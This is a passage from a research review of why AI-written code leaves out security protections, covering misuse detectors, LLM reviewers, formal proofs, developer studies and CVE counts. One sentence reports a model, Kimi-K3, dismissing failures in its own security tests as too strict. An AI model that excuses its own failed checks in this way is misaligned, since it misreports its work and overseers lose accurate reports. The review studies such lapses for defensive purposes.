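CryptoGuard's rules cover several of the faults that functional tests miss, including fixed salts, predictable random generators and certificate checks that accept anything. However, they catch only one of the three faulty encryption programs. Version 1 breaks the rule against ECB mode. Version 2 uses a fixed nonce with GCM, but the rule against fixed starting values applies only to CBC mode. Version 3 lacks authentication, but no rule requires it.

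These gaps are in the rules, not the technique. *CRYPTBARA* (Cho, Yu and Woo, 2025) presents a newer detector for Python that has rules for both a fresh random starting value for each use and a mode that detects tampering.

Rules that set numeric minimums also go out of date. CryptoGuard requires at least 1,000 iterations when a program derives a key from a password. The minimum is 10,000 in Wickert and colleagues' list of vulnerabilities and 100,000 in CryptBara's rules. A program that uses 20,000 iterations would pass CryptoGuard's check but fail CryptBara's.

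No standard rule covers an application's own policies, such as who may open a customer's invoice.

### How much do analysers miss?

CodeQL covers far more than cryptography. It stores a program's structure in a database and runs queries on that database. Many of these queries look for a path from outside input to a dangerous operation. CodeQL can find only patterns that someone has written a query for.

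In 2022, Siddiq and Santos tested GitHub's Copilot with SecurityEval, a collection of Python prompts that each invite one known weakness. CodeQL found the target weakness in 18.46% of Copilot's samples, while manual inspection found it in 73.84%, so CodeQL caught at most a quarter of what people found. Copilot's model and CodeQL's queries have changed since, but a count of vulnerabilities from CodeQL alone may still be far too low. CodeQL's only two reports on the Rust programs that Elsayed and colleagues collected were false alarms.

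Small differences in how a programmer writes a mistake can also hide it. In one of Cho and colleagues' examples, a separate function supplies the iteration count, so a tool that checks only the call to the cryptographic library misses the number.

### How many alarms are false?

Wickert and colleagues ran CogniCrypt on 936 open-source Java projects maintained mainly by professionals. The tool reported misuse in 185 (88%) of the 210 projects that used a cryptographic library. They then checked a random sample of 157 reports by hand. They could not make sense of 31, and judged 93 of the other 126 (about 74%) correct.

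Mistakes in the rules caused 17 of the false alarms. One rule misspelled OAEP, a secure way of preparing data for RSA encryption, as "OEAP", so the tool reported programs that used it correctly.

Some of the correct reports were of little use. Nine concerned code with no security purpose, such as a broken hash function used only to detect whether a file had changed. Another 22 concerned secrets stored as ordinary Java text. Such text stays in memory longer than necessary, but some Java interfaces require it. Wickert and colleagues call a report an effective false positive if it is technically right but the developer won't act on it.

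Developers replied about 22 of the 55 misuses reported to their projects. One project fixed its code, while 15 considered the report an effective false positive. The developers weren't necessarily right, since one project replied that it ignores misuse in the libraries it depends on, even though such misuse may still be unsafe.

Chen and colleagues looked for the causes of false alarms in three detectors. They ran CryptoGuard and CogniCrypt on 3,489 open-source Android apps and found that a noticeable share of the reported constant keys and passwords came from bugs in the detectors. In one case, a program used the same temporary variable twice:

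```
temp = "jks"               (the name of a file format)
open_keystore(temp)
temp = settings.password
load_keystore(temp)
```

CryptoGuard's backward trace assumed that each variable receives only one value, so it followed "temp" past the real password to the first line and reported "jks" as a hard-coded password.

Other alarms came from rules that ignore context. A library that builds GCM out of single-block AES operations has to call ECB mode, and a detector that forbids ECB everywhere will report the call.

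The researchers picked common reports and ones that looked wrong, so their sample can't give an overall error rate. But they concluded that earlier studies had overestimated misuse, and expected overly strict rules to have affected other detectors too, including the one behind the 88% figure for Android apps. They also point out that there is a bad incentive if papers compete on how many misuses they find, because a more precise tool can look worse than one that raises false alarms.

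### AI models as reviewers

A language model can use a variable's name and the surrounding code to infer what the code is for, which might avoid the alarms about harmless hashes. In *Exploring Automatic Cryptographic API Misuse Detection in the Era of LLMs*, Xia, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 Turbo, on benchmarks containing 207 known misuses. They first had to rename the test programs, because a name like "UntrustedPRNGCase1" gives away the answer to a language model, though not to a conventional analyser.

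The researchers used two prompts to ask models to find misuse. One set no limits on what the model could report, and the other described six categories, such as hard-coded passwords and improper certificate checks. They also queried each model repeatedly and used the collected answers to check its reports. Their analysis of 11,940 reports found that without such measures, more than half of the reports could be false, even those from GPT-4. With the narrower prompt and the checking step, models found nearly 90% of the known misuses, more than the best conventional analysers did.

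A narrower request has a cost, however, because none of the six categories names missing authentication.

Xia and colleagues then used a model to examine open-source projects and found 63 misuses. The developers acknowledged 46 and had fixed six by the time of the paper. Much newer models have since replaced all five that the study tested.

CryptBara combines the two approaches. It traces where keys and settings come from, as a conventional analyser does, and then gives a model the code, the trace and a set of security rules. Cho and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a program that asks for a password and uses "default key" if the user leaves it blank. They argue that older tools can follow both paths through the program without detecting that using the default is dangerous.

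They report the F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of reports that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of real faults that the tool finds:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

CryptBara's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 95.43% on an existing benchmark and 84% on more complex programs from real security fixes. The better of two older tools scored 73.68% and 70.59%, respectively. For comparison, a tool with 90% precision and 60% recall would score 72%. CryptBara also reported 172 misuses in popular Python projects. The researchers sent 22 serious ones to the maintainers, who confirmed them and had patched four when the researchers reported the results.

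More recent work looks for faults that no general rule describes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) covers bugs that break the implicit rules for how a program should work but rarely cause the crashes that automated tools look for. The company tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best. This suggests that current models can sometimes infer a rule from the code, unlike tools that check for a fixed list of misuses.

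### Does the reviewer share the writer's blind spots?

Suppose a model leaves out authentication in 40 of 100 programs, and a reviewer that misses 10% of all faults checks them. If the reviewer overlooks missing authentication as often as other faults, about four unsafe programs get through. If the reviewer also has a blind spot for authentication and never flags its absence, all 40 do. An average detection rate can't distinguish these cases. The benchmarks above don't show which is more likely, because they use test cases and code from existing projects, not code written by the reviewing models.

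A model may find its own mistake if it had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it. GPT-4 sometimes wrote code with a broken hash function and then recommended a better one below the code, so it would probably have caught the fault if asked to review the code. Asking the model to review its code is less likely to help when it lacks the knowledge. Xia and colleagues found that gaps in cryptographic knowledge and misreadings of code kept causing errors even in their best set-up.

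An AI reviewer may also find a fault and excuse it, as Kimi-K3 did on LSCBench when it dismissed failures in its own security tests by calling the tests too strict. A model from another company might make different mistakes, but it may have learned from much of the same public code. A conventional analyser is more clearly independent, because its rules don't depend on what the model has learned to treat as normal.

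### What a proof adds

A test checks chosen inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. The encrypt-then-decrypt test corresponds to this property:

decrypt(*k*, encrypt(*k*, *m*)) = *m* for every key *k* and every message *m*.

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. An AI model can therefore write the proof without anyone having to trust the model or read its work.

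But all four encryption programs have this property, so proving it would not make the faulty ones safer. To rule out tampering, someone has to state and prove a different property, for example, that nobody without the key has a realistic chance of producing a new message that decrypt accepts. The proof would also have to assume that AES is secure, which nobody has proved.

### What Anthropic and Theorem proved

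In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. It produced the proofs with Theorem, a verification company. The project reused each library's fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to check for crashes, so it didn't need a new property written for each library.

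Each fuzz test has a harness, a short program that passes input bytes to the library. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the project turned these tests into proofs. It compiled the harness and the library into one program, with added checks that turn memory errors into crashes. Software then generated the statement that this program never crashes, and Claude wrote a proof of it for a proof checker called Rocq. When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the statement for the patched version.

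The exact property, established for 239 harnesses, is that for every input smaller than 64 MB the program

- finishes normally;
- never breaks the rules of memory safety;
- never fails an assertion, a check written into the code.

This holds for every operating system response and every memory layout that the mathematical model allows. The model covers single-threaded Linux programs on RISC-V processors. Some harnesses also assert that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, and their proofs cover that too.

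EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The older proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Claude also found hundreds of bugs, including some that fuzzing would have been unlikely to reach because they needed inputs of tens of megabytes. OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, reports a further proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard.

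These are substantial guarantees about memory errors, the type of weakness that agents already handled best on LSCBench. A proof that a program won't crash doesn't show that its keys are unpredictable or that it withholds private data.

It may not even cover all memory errors in the library, because a harness usually makes one fixed series of calls. Lim and colleagues show the problem with a small example library that hands out data in pieces. Its reading function limits each request to the total size of the data when it should use the amount remaining. If the data has 64 bytes and a caller asks for 40 bytes twice, the second read runs

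40 + 40 − 64 = 16 bytes

past the end. The harness reads only once, so the no-crash property is true of it while the library remains faulty.

Their remedy is a harness that turns its input into any series of calls the library allows. It has to exclude illegal series, since a caller that reads from a closed file can cause a crash that is not due to a bug in the library. Lim and colleagues wrote such harnesses for 29 libraries and published them as challenges, because proofs about arbitrarily long series of calls are harder to write.

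### Proving secrecy and authentication

Proofs can also cover the properties that ordinary tests miss. In November 2026, *AlphaProof Code*, by Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, presented proofs about the reference code for Signal, the protocol behind the encrypted messaging app. The Google DeepMind system proved authentication and the secrecy of the initial key exchange. It also proved forward secrecy, which protects earlier messages if someone later steals a key, and post-compromise security, which makes a conversation secure again after a theft. The proofs apply to the machine code, so they also account for what the compiler did.

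The AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a checker verified. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which state the properties and describe how the processor behaves. An agent wrote the properties under human guidance. Signal's designers had already worked out what the protocol should guarantee, which few people do before asking a model for code.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes another AI-assisted project, which proved that xv6, a small operating system, doesn't crash and runs several simple programs correctly. The proofs don't rule out one program learning another's data. That kind of secrecy, like the rule for failed logins, concerns how several runs compare.

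### When the stated property is wrong

An AI model can write the property as well as the proof, and then nobody may notice that it has stated the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example in which a model had to translate a false claim into formal language:

if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51.

The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45, but the model's translation declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything can be proved from an impossible assumption, including the false claim. A security property can fail in the same way, for example if it covers only messages that no attacker would send.

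Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit if experts are needed, but they also cite independent evidence. In one study, AI-written specifications for Rust programs accepted wrong outputs or left out assumptions about the input, and AI judges missed a quarter of these failures. A proof therefore doesn't remove shared blind spots if models both write and review the property being proved.

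A proof can also rest on faulty software. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a fuzz test of a version of zlib that had been proved correct in Lean, a language for proofs and programs. The test found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code every Lean program needs. An excerpt on jmason.ie (2026) adds that the test found a second fault, in a part that had no specification, which let an attacker make the program unavailable.

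Stating a property can be useful even before it is proved. Engineers working on the Monad blockchain tried to prove that accounts could always pay their fees, and category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that the attempt exposed a design mistake before anyone had written the code.

### Methods and properties compared

The entries below assume that someone uses each method competently.

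| Property | Security test | Misuse analyser | AI reviewer | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects altered messages | Yes, with a suitable altered message | If a rule requires authentication | Often, especially if asked | Yes, if stated |
| Never repeats a nonce | Finds fixed nonces by comparing runs | Finds constants, but not every reuse | Finds reuse visible in the code | Yes, within the system modelled |
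| Uses an unpredictable key | No | Finds constants and unsuitable generators | The same, and some unsafe defaults | Only by assuming a secure source of randomness |
| Follows a policy on who may see what | Once someone states the policy | Not with standard rules | Sometimes infers the policy | Once someone states the policy |
| Uses strong enough parameters | By comparing settings with a minimum | Yes, if the rule is current | Yes, if its knowledge is current | If the property includes the minimum |
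| Leaks nothing through timing | By measurement, if the leak is large enough | Needs a specialised tool | Only leaks visible in the source | Yes, for the form of the code analysed |
| Has no memory errors | If an input triggers one | Outside its scope | Finds some | Yes, for the uses covered |

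## Do people notice the omissions before the code is released?

People often miss the omissions before release. In experiments, developers who knew their code would be checked for security still submitted code with missing protections, and many believed it was secure. Experts miss them too. In 2025, Cloudflare released a login library, written largely by Claude and reviewed by engineers, that lacked a check its author knew was essential.

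### Two experiments with early assistants

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI code model, and the other 14 had no AI. Everyone could search the web, and the instructions described the problems as security-related.

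The researchers graded each answer both for whether it worked and for whether it was secure. The table covers the five tasks they analysed.

| Task | Worked and secure, with AI | Worked and secure, without AI | Worked but had a security fault, with AI | Worked but had a security fault, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% | 45% | 36% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% | 52% | 43% |
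| Open files in one folder only | 6% | 21% | 39% | 14% |
| Add a row to a database | 24% | 43% | 27% | 21% |
| Format a number in C | 0% | 7% | 15% | 14% |

In the encryption task, some participants who used the AI submitted ciphers that only replace each letter with another, which would pass a test that encrypts a message and then decrypts it. Another participant received code that used an authenticated mode but returned the ciphertext without its authentication tag. The participant concluded that the tag wasn't needed and submitted the code.

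Most of the signing faults came from a library with an unsafe source of randomness. The task used ECDSA, a variant of DSA that also needs a secret number for each signature. One participant fixed an error in the assistant's code, wrote tests to check that it worked, and submitted the code once the tests passed. Those tests couldn't show whether an attacker could predict the secret number.

On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those whose encryption was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it, although the second figure comes from at most six people.

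The groups were small. In the signing task, one of 33 people with AI produced a working, secure answer, compared with three of 14 without it. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and adjusted for participants' experience, the difference in security had a *p*-value of 0.056. If the assistant had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 6% of the time. The paper's summary, that AI users wrote "significantly less secure code", is therefore slightly stronger than its combined result.

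Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found little added risk. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Half had an assistant, based on a weaker Codex model, that suggested code as they typed. All received basic functional tests to run on their code.

The researchers set out to show that the assistant did not raise the rate of severe bugs per line by more than 10%. If the average rates are *r*₁ with AI and *r*₀ without, the claim is

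*r*₁ < 1.1 × *r*₀.

The evidence supported this for code that compiled (*p* = 0.04) but fell just short of the usual significance threshold for code that passed the tests (*p* = 0.06). The AI users had fewer severe bugs per line on average, but they also wrote more lines. Functions that passed the basic tests contained almost the same number of severe bugs in both groups, an average of 2.24 with AI and 2.14 without, so neither group's tests caught much.

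Sandoval and colleagues also traced where the AI users' bugs came from. The students had typed 63% of the bugs themselves, and about the same share of the code (60%). But suggestions could spread a mistake. In one bug, the program kept a reference to an item's name instead of copying the name, so it might later read memory that it no longer owned. Of the 24 AI users who made this mistake, 17 first saw it in a suggestion. When a student made the mistake first, the assistant often suggested it elsewhere.

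### Why the two results differ

The experiments tested different kinds of mistake. Perry's encryption and signing tasks required people to choose a library, a mode and a source of randomness, and the assistant often chose badly for them. The shopping list task involved no such choices, and its main difficulty was remembering to check every pointer and text length, which students often forgot with or without help. Results from Perry's own C task were also inconclusive about whether the assistant helped or harmed security.

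People in Perry's study could ask the assistant for a whole solution and paste it in, while the students in the other study received short suggestions within code they were writing. One study graded complete answers, and the other counted bugs per line. Given these differences, the results are compatible. Both are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old.

### Newer assistants, similar blind spots

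Two experiments published in 2026 found no significant loss of security from using AI. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers, mostly freelancers, to add accounts and saved links to a website. A third used no AI, a third the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third the paid version. The instructions told everyone to pay attention to security.

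The researchers gave one point for each of five protections. Among the 138 people whose code worked, the average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. These differences were not statistically significant.

The results behind these averages varied by protection. About 40% of the developers without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19% of those with AI. But in all three groups, at least 93% left out protection against cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended. A developer who tries out the site sends only intended requests, so the site seems to work.

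More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, but Jost and colleagues found no significant benefit from security experience. One participant said they trusted Gemini's code because they did not know enough about security to judge it.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 44 professional developers. Each did one Java task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without AI. One task was to open a TLS connection. The other was to let a desktop program count a user's unread Gmail messages through OAuth, which gives a program access to someone's account without revealing the password.

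With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers produced a working program for the harder task, OAuth, compared with 10 of 22 without it. Everyone completed the TLS task, but Copilot cut the average time from 26 minutes to 14.

None of the programs from either group was fully secure, although the developers knew that the researchers would evaluate security. All 44 TLS programs failed to check the server's name, as GPT-4's TLS socket programs had in the earlier Java study. The standard was strict in other respects. For example, the researchers counted it as a fault to leave the TLS version to Java's default settings, which may be safe.

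After each task, the developers rated their agreement with the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely." This table shows how many disagreed.

| Task | With Copilot | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| TLS connection | 1 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| OAuth login | 2 of 22 | 5 of 22 |

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Some developers may have had doubts and chosen a neutral answer, which Mousavi and colleagues did not count as recognising a problem.

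Only two developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. One asked it to review the OAuth code, received advice that included storing login tokens more safely, and finished without changing anything. The other asked it to act as a security expert, but Copilot's first TLS program accepted any certificate. Copilot fixed this when asked to double-check, though the final program still didn't check the server's name.

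### Can the model warn the user?

A user who can't judge the code might ask the model how likely the code is to be secure. The answer is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the programs it rates as 80% likely to be secure are in fact secure.

In February 2026, Siddiq and colleagues tested this on three models. Each wrote 12,000 programs for 100 security-related Python tasks and then, in a separate request, estimated the chance that each program was secure. The researchers sorted the programs into ten groups by the model's confidence and calculated

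error = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |*s*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|.

Here *N* is the total number of programs. Group *i* contains *n*ᵢ programs, of which a share *s*ᵢ is secure, and the model's average confidence in them is *c*ᵢ. Suppose a model is 90% confident in 60 programs and 50% confident in another 40, but only a quarter of each group is secure. The error is

0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.49.

A perfectly calibrated model would have an error of zero.

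| Model | Programs that worked and were secure | Error, all programs | Error, working programs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12–15% | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16–17% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 5–7% | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Across all programs, nearly all the error came from the models' overconfidence. The study counted broken programs as insecure, so these figures also reflect models' mistakes about whether their code would run. The last column is therefore more relevant to someone who has already run the code. Removing the broken programs reduced the error by about a third, but the models' estimates were still unreliable.

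The paper is less clear about how often a model was confidently wrong. It first reports that 34% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were insecure even though the model had rated them at least 80% likely to be secure. A later table gives 17% for the same model and tasks. Both figures are shares of all the model's programs, so neither shows how often a confident rating was wrong.

The models' errors rose to about 0.7 when they were asked to fix known vulnerabilities in real projects. Much of the increase came from fixes that didn't compile, which the researchers also counted as insecure. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are older, lightweight models, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best current models judge their own code.

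### A login library that experts reviewed

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, released workers-oauth-provider in 2025 to help developers build OAuth login servers. According to the project's notes, Claude wrote most of the code, and engineers who knew the relevant standards reviewed every line. The lead developer, Kenton Varda, wrote in the notes that he was initially sceptical about using AI for such work but that the experience changed his mind. The team also published the prompts in the project's history, so outsiders could see how Claude had produced the code.

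An OAuth login has four main steps:

1. A program sends the user's browser to the login server, along with a return address.
2. The user logs in and approves the program's request.
3. The server sends the browser to the return address with a one-time code.
4. The program exchanges the code for a token that gives access to the account.

Each program registers its return addresses in advance. The server must compare the address in step 1 with that list, because otherwise it could send the code to an attacker. Cloudflare's library made this comparison only in step 4, after the server had sent the code. The fault is listed as CVE-2025-4143 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

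According to Cloudflare's description, reproduced in OpenCVE (2025), an attacker could impersonate a user who had already approved a program and later visited a malicious website. The attack works only if the server approves repeat requests automatically, as many servers do. Cloudflare rated the severity at 6 out of 10.

The second fault, CVE-2025-4144, involved Proof Key for Code Exchange, or PKCE. With PKCE, the program creates a random secret, sends a value derived from it in step 1, and must present the secret itself in step 4, so someone who steals only the code can't use it. The library included this check, but GCVE's *PKCE bypass via downgrade attack* (2025) records that an attacker could make the library skip it.

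Cloudflare rated the second fault 5.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 9.8 on an older version of the scale. The lower rating fits the description better, because PKCE is an extra layer of protection and an attacker would still have to obtain an authorization code. Cloudflare had fixed both faults by the time it published the records on 1 May 2025, and a US government assessment the same day listed no known exploitation of either.

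A normal login test would have passed with both faults present. A legitimate program sends a registered address and the correct secret, so the user logs in and the token works. Finding the faults requires negative tests, one with an unregistered return address and others with a wrong or missing secret.

In the description on OpenCVE, the library's author calls the missing address check a "well-known, basic mistake" and admits thinking a lot about the requirement during the design but then forgetting to make sure the code included it. Reviewers had to notice that the check was missing from code that otherwise handled return addresses sensibly. One case can't show whether the same team would have caught the omission if they had written the library by hand.

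Neil Madden, a security specialist who wrote a book on protecting APIs, reviewed the library on a personal blog in June 2025. Madden thought it was a decent first version but that its tests covered far too little for a login service, and wanted at least one test for every requirement in the standard. A test for the return-address requirement would have caught the first fault even if every reviewer had forgotten that requirement.

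### What reaches released software

Records of real programming sessions also suggest that human involvement matters. *SWE-chat* (2026) examined commits (saved sets of changes to a project) from people who used coding agents, running the static analyser Semgrep before and after each commit to count new warnings. Vibe-coded commits added 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together and 0.12 when people worked alone. The projects and programmers may have differed in other ways, and a warning is not a confirmed vulnerability.

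Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* looks for AI-written faults among vulnerabilities that people have already reported. According to Not Elon's *35 New CVEs in March From AI-Generated Code*, the project starts with a public report, finds the commit that fixed the fault, traces the code back to the commit that introduced it, and looks for signs that an AI tool helped write that earlier commit. Omissions can be difficult to trace this way, because a missing check has no line of its own.

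*VibeGuard* (2026) puts the total at 74 vulnerabilities by 20 March 2026. Four days later, the project's own page listed 78, based on a search of 46,831 reports dating from May 2025 onward. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. Greater use of AI could explain the rise even if the quality of its code had not changed.

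The total of 74 cases is a lower bound for three reasons. The method starts from a fix, and only 24% of the reports came with one. An AI-written commit may carry no sign of the tool, and most of the faults that may exist have not been reported. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao of the Georgia Tech team estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher. That would be 370 to 740 cases, but the estimate is an extrapolation from projects where the team could confirm only some of the cases.

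The count isn't a vulnerability rate either, because calculating a rate would require knowing how much AI-written code the search covered. Zhao warns against dividing 74 by the roughly 50,000 public vulnerabilities and concluding that AI writes unusually safe code. Zhao attributes the low count to the limits of detection, since Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub.

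Several of the listed cases involve authentication or permissions:

- MyTube, a web application, let someone who had not logged in gain administrator rights by registering a passkey, a login credential based on digital signatures.
- OpenClaw, an AI agent program, identified approved senders by display names, which anyone could change to match an approved one.
- Another OpenClaw component had a list of permitted users, but accepted everyone if the list was empty.

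The list also includes a weakness in wolfCrypt, a cryptographic library used in small devices. Its code for two algorithms designed to resist attacks by quantum computers lacked adequate protection against someone who physically disturbs the chip during a calculation. Ordinary tests would not reveal this because they run on an undisturbed chip.

The ten most recent entries on the page all list GPT-5.4 as the verifier, and Georgia Tech SSLab warns that its results may contain errors. It is therefore less certain that AI introduced a given vulnerability than that the vulnerability exists.

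## Why do models leave security out, and what reduces it?

Models leave security out partly because users don't ask for it and partly because the easiest working code is often insecure. Researchers also blame insecure examples in training data and training that rewards passing tests, but few experiments have isolated either cause. Most of the evidence comes from changing one thing, such as the request, the model or the library, and counting the security faults that remain.

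### Asking for secure code

Wu and colleagues reran four of their agents on all 450 LSCBench tasks, adding one sentence to each description to request code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities as well as functional.

| Model | Worked and secure, original request | Worked and secure, with the sentence | Change in points | Working programs still insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | +21.5 | 47% |
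| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +16.9 | 56% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +15.6 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | +1.1 | 73% |

The share of programs that worked changed by about three points at most, so the models did not gain security by writing code that did less. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 111 working, secure solutions to 208, so it could evidently write secure versions of many programs it had first written insecurely. This supports the view that silence about security is one cause. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only five, which could be chance because each agent tried each task once.

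Prompts that don't mention security can't be the only cause, since no model solved even half of the tasks securely when a security reminder was added. Wu and colleagues suggest that models also lack secure-coding knowledge. The reminder may also have been too general. The three models that responded to it reached about 50% on memory safety, file paths and deserialization (rebuilding program objects from stored data), but they still almost never worked out which data to withhold.

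*From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* tried a more specific instruction on its Java tasks, telling the model to write secure, modern code and avoid outdated algorithms and modes. Misuse among valid programs fell by 18.9 points for GPT-5.5, from 36.6% to 17.7%, but by only 5.2 points for Llama-3.3-70B, from 58.5% to 53.3%. *Broken by Default* (2026), which used formal verification to detect vulnerabilities, found that a security prompt improved results by four points on average, close to the 2.5 points in CIPHER.

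*Broken by Default* also had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, review vulnerable programs they had written themselves. They recognised the problem in 70 of 89 cases (79%). This figure doesn't account for false alarms on sound code, but it suggests that these models could often spot a fault and didn't use that ability while writing the code.

### Insecure examples in training data

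Models learn to program largely from public code, so they may repeat its common mistakes. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) studied one insecure pattern, widespread on GitHub, that lets a visitor fetch files from outside the folder a program is meant to share. Popular chatbots wrote vulnerable code in 76 of 80 samples. When the researchers asked for a secure version, 56 of 80 samples were still vulnerable. When they asked the chatbots to secure their own earlier code, 42 of 80 were still vulnerable.

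*Broken by Default* points to a similar pattern in C, where a program often calculates how much memory to reserve by multiplying a number of items by their size. If the result is too large for the computer's number format, it wraps around to a small one. With 32-bit numbers, for example,

1,073,741,825 items × 4 bytes = 4,294,967,300, which wraps around to 4.

The program then reserves 4 bytes for over four billion bytes of data. Public C code rarely checks for this, and neither did the models. Even explicitly telling the models to guard against it had no measurable effect on the memory-allocation tasks.

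Both results fit the training-data explanation, but neither study included a model trained on safer code for comparison. Xia and Alalfi (2025) attempted that comparison in *Taught by the Flawed*. They collected 113,811 Python functions from open-source projects and removed the 6,965 (6%) flagged by Bandit, a static analyser. They then trained one copy of a small model, CodeT5, on all the functions and another on the filtered set, and gave both five programming requests.

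Neither copy could program well enough for a useful test. When asked to encrypt a string, both wrote code that repeatedly checked its input but never encrypted it. The clearest difference was in a database lookup. The copy trained on unfiltered data inserted the username directly into the database command, so a malicious username could change what the command does. The filtered copy used placeholders, which prevent this. Xia and Alalfi call the evidence weak. Both copies also started from a model already trained on public code, so the filtered copy had probably seen insecure examples too.

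Filtering of this kind would still leave many omissions. Bandit can flag a broken hash function or a hardcoded password, but not a missing authentication step. The paper's sample answer to the encryption request uses CTR mode without authentication. It also creates a random key inside the function and never returns it, so nobody could decrypt the result.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

The Java study also tested whether reference material reduces misuse. For each task, a search program picked five passages from a collection of 2,954 and inserted them into the request. The passages came from documentation, security guides, secure code examples and descriptions of known misuse. The most consistent search method was dense retrieval, which turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and picks the passages whose lists are closest to the task's. Three versions of it cut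 misuse by 29.0 to 32.7 points for Llama and 22.4 to 31.0 points for GPT-5.5.

Comparing these gains with those from the instruction helps show whether a model lacks security knowledge or has it but doesn't apply it. The instruction alone improved GPT-5.5 by 18.9 points, so a large part of the benefit of retrieval may have come from the reminder about security. Llama improved by only 5.2 points with the instruction but by about 30 with the passages, so it seems to have needed their content.

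The researchers then limited the search to one kind of passage at a time.

| Passages supplied | Misuse, Llama-3.3-70B | Misuse, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 36.6% |
| Library documentation | 45.7% | 23.1% |
| Official developer guides | 39.4% | 14.0% |
| Secure code examples | 21.4% | 10.5% |
| Descriptions of known misuse | 29.5% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5's zero in the last row covers 1,016 valid programs, but the descriptions came from the same list of misuse types that the researchers used for scoring. The result shows that GPT-5.5 can follow a list of prohibitions, but not that it would avoid a fault missing from the list, such as encryption without authentication. Llama had the same descriptions available and still misused a library in 29.5% of its valid programs.

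The code examples are better evidence because nobody wrote them for these tasks. However, the researchers had screened them for known misuse, which gave them an advantage. Documentation helped least, perhaps because it describes what each function does but not how to combine functions safely.

*RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) shows that the form of the security material given to a model matters for other vulnerabilities too. It used a language model to condense 704 past vulnerabilities and their fixes into guidelines, and cut each code example down to the lines relevant to security. With this material, the share of programs that passed both the functional tests and a CodeQL check on 94 programming problems rose by 2.5 to 13.6 percentage points across six models. Raw examples helped much less and sometimes lowered the share. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, it was 59.7% with no help, 55.6% with raw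 examples and 65.6% with the condensed material.

A security score alone is misleading. In the same comparison, INDICT, a rival method in which AI critics debate and revise the code, raised the share of DeepSeek-V3's programs that passed the security check from 71.4% to 85.6%, but the share that passed both the check and the functional tests fell from 64.6% to 29.6%.

### Steering a model from the inside

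A user can't easily tell whether a model lacks a piece of knowledge or has it and doesn't use it. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (October 2026) studies this by changing the model's internal calculations while it writes. A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations.

The researchers built pairs of programs that differ in one cryptographic choice, such as a random key or a fixed one:

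4 languages × 10 types of misuse × 300 programs × 4 code layouts = 48,000 pairs.

Their method, CrypSteer, uses the pairs to find a direction in the activations that separates safer choices from less safe ones:

1. Run both programs through the model, average each program's activations at one chosen layer, and subtract the insecure average from the secure one. The difference is a repair vector.
2. Scale every repair vector to the same length. Some types of repair produce vectors 14 to 22 times as long as others and would otherwise dominate.
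3. Find one direction, *v*, that as many types of repair as possible share.

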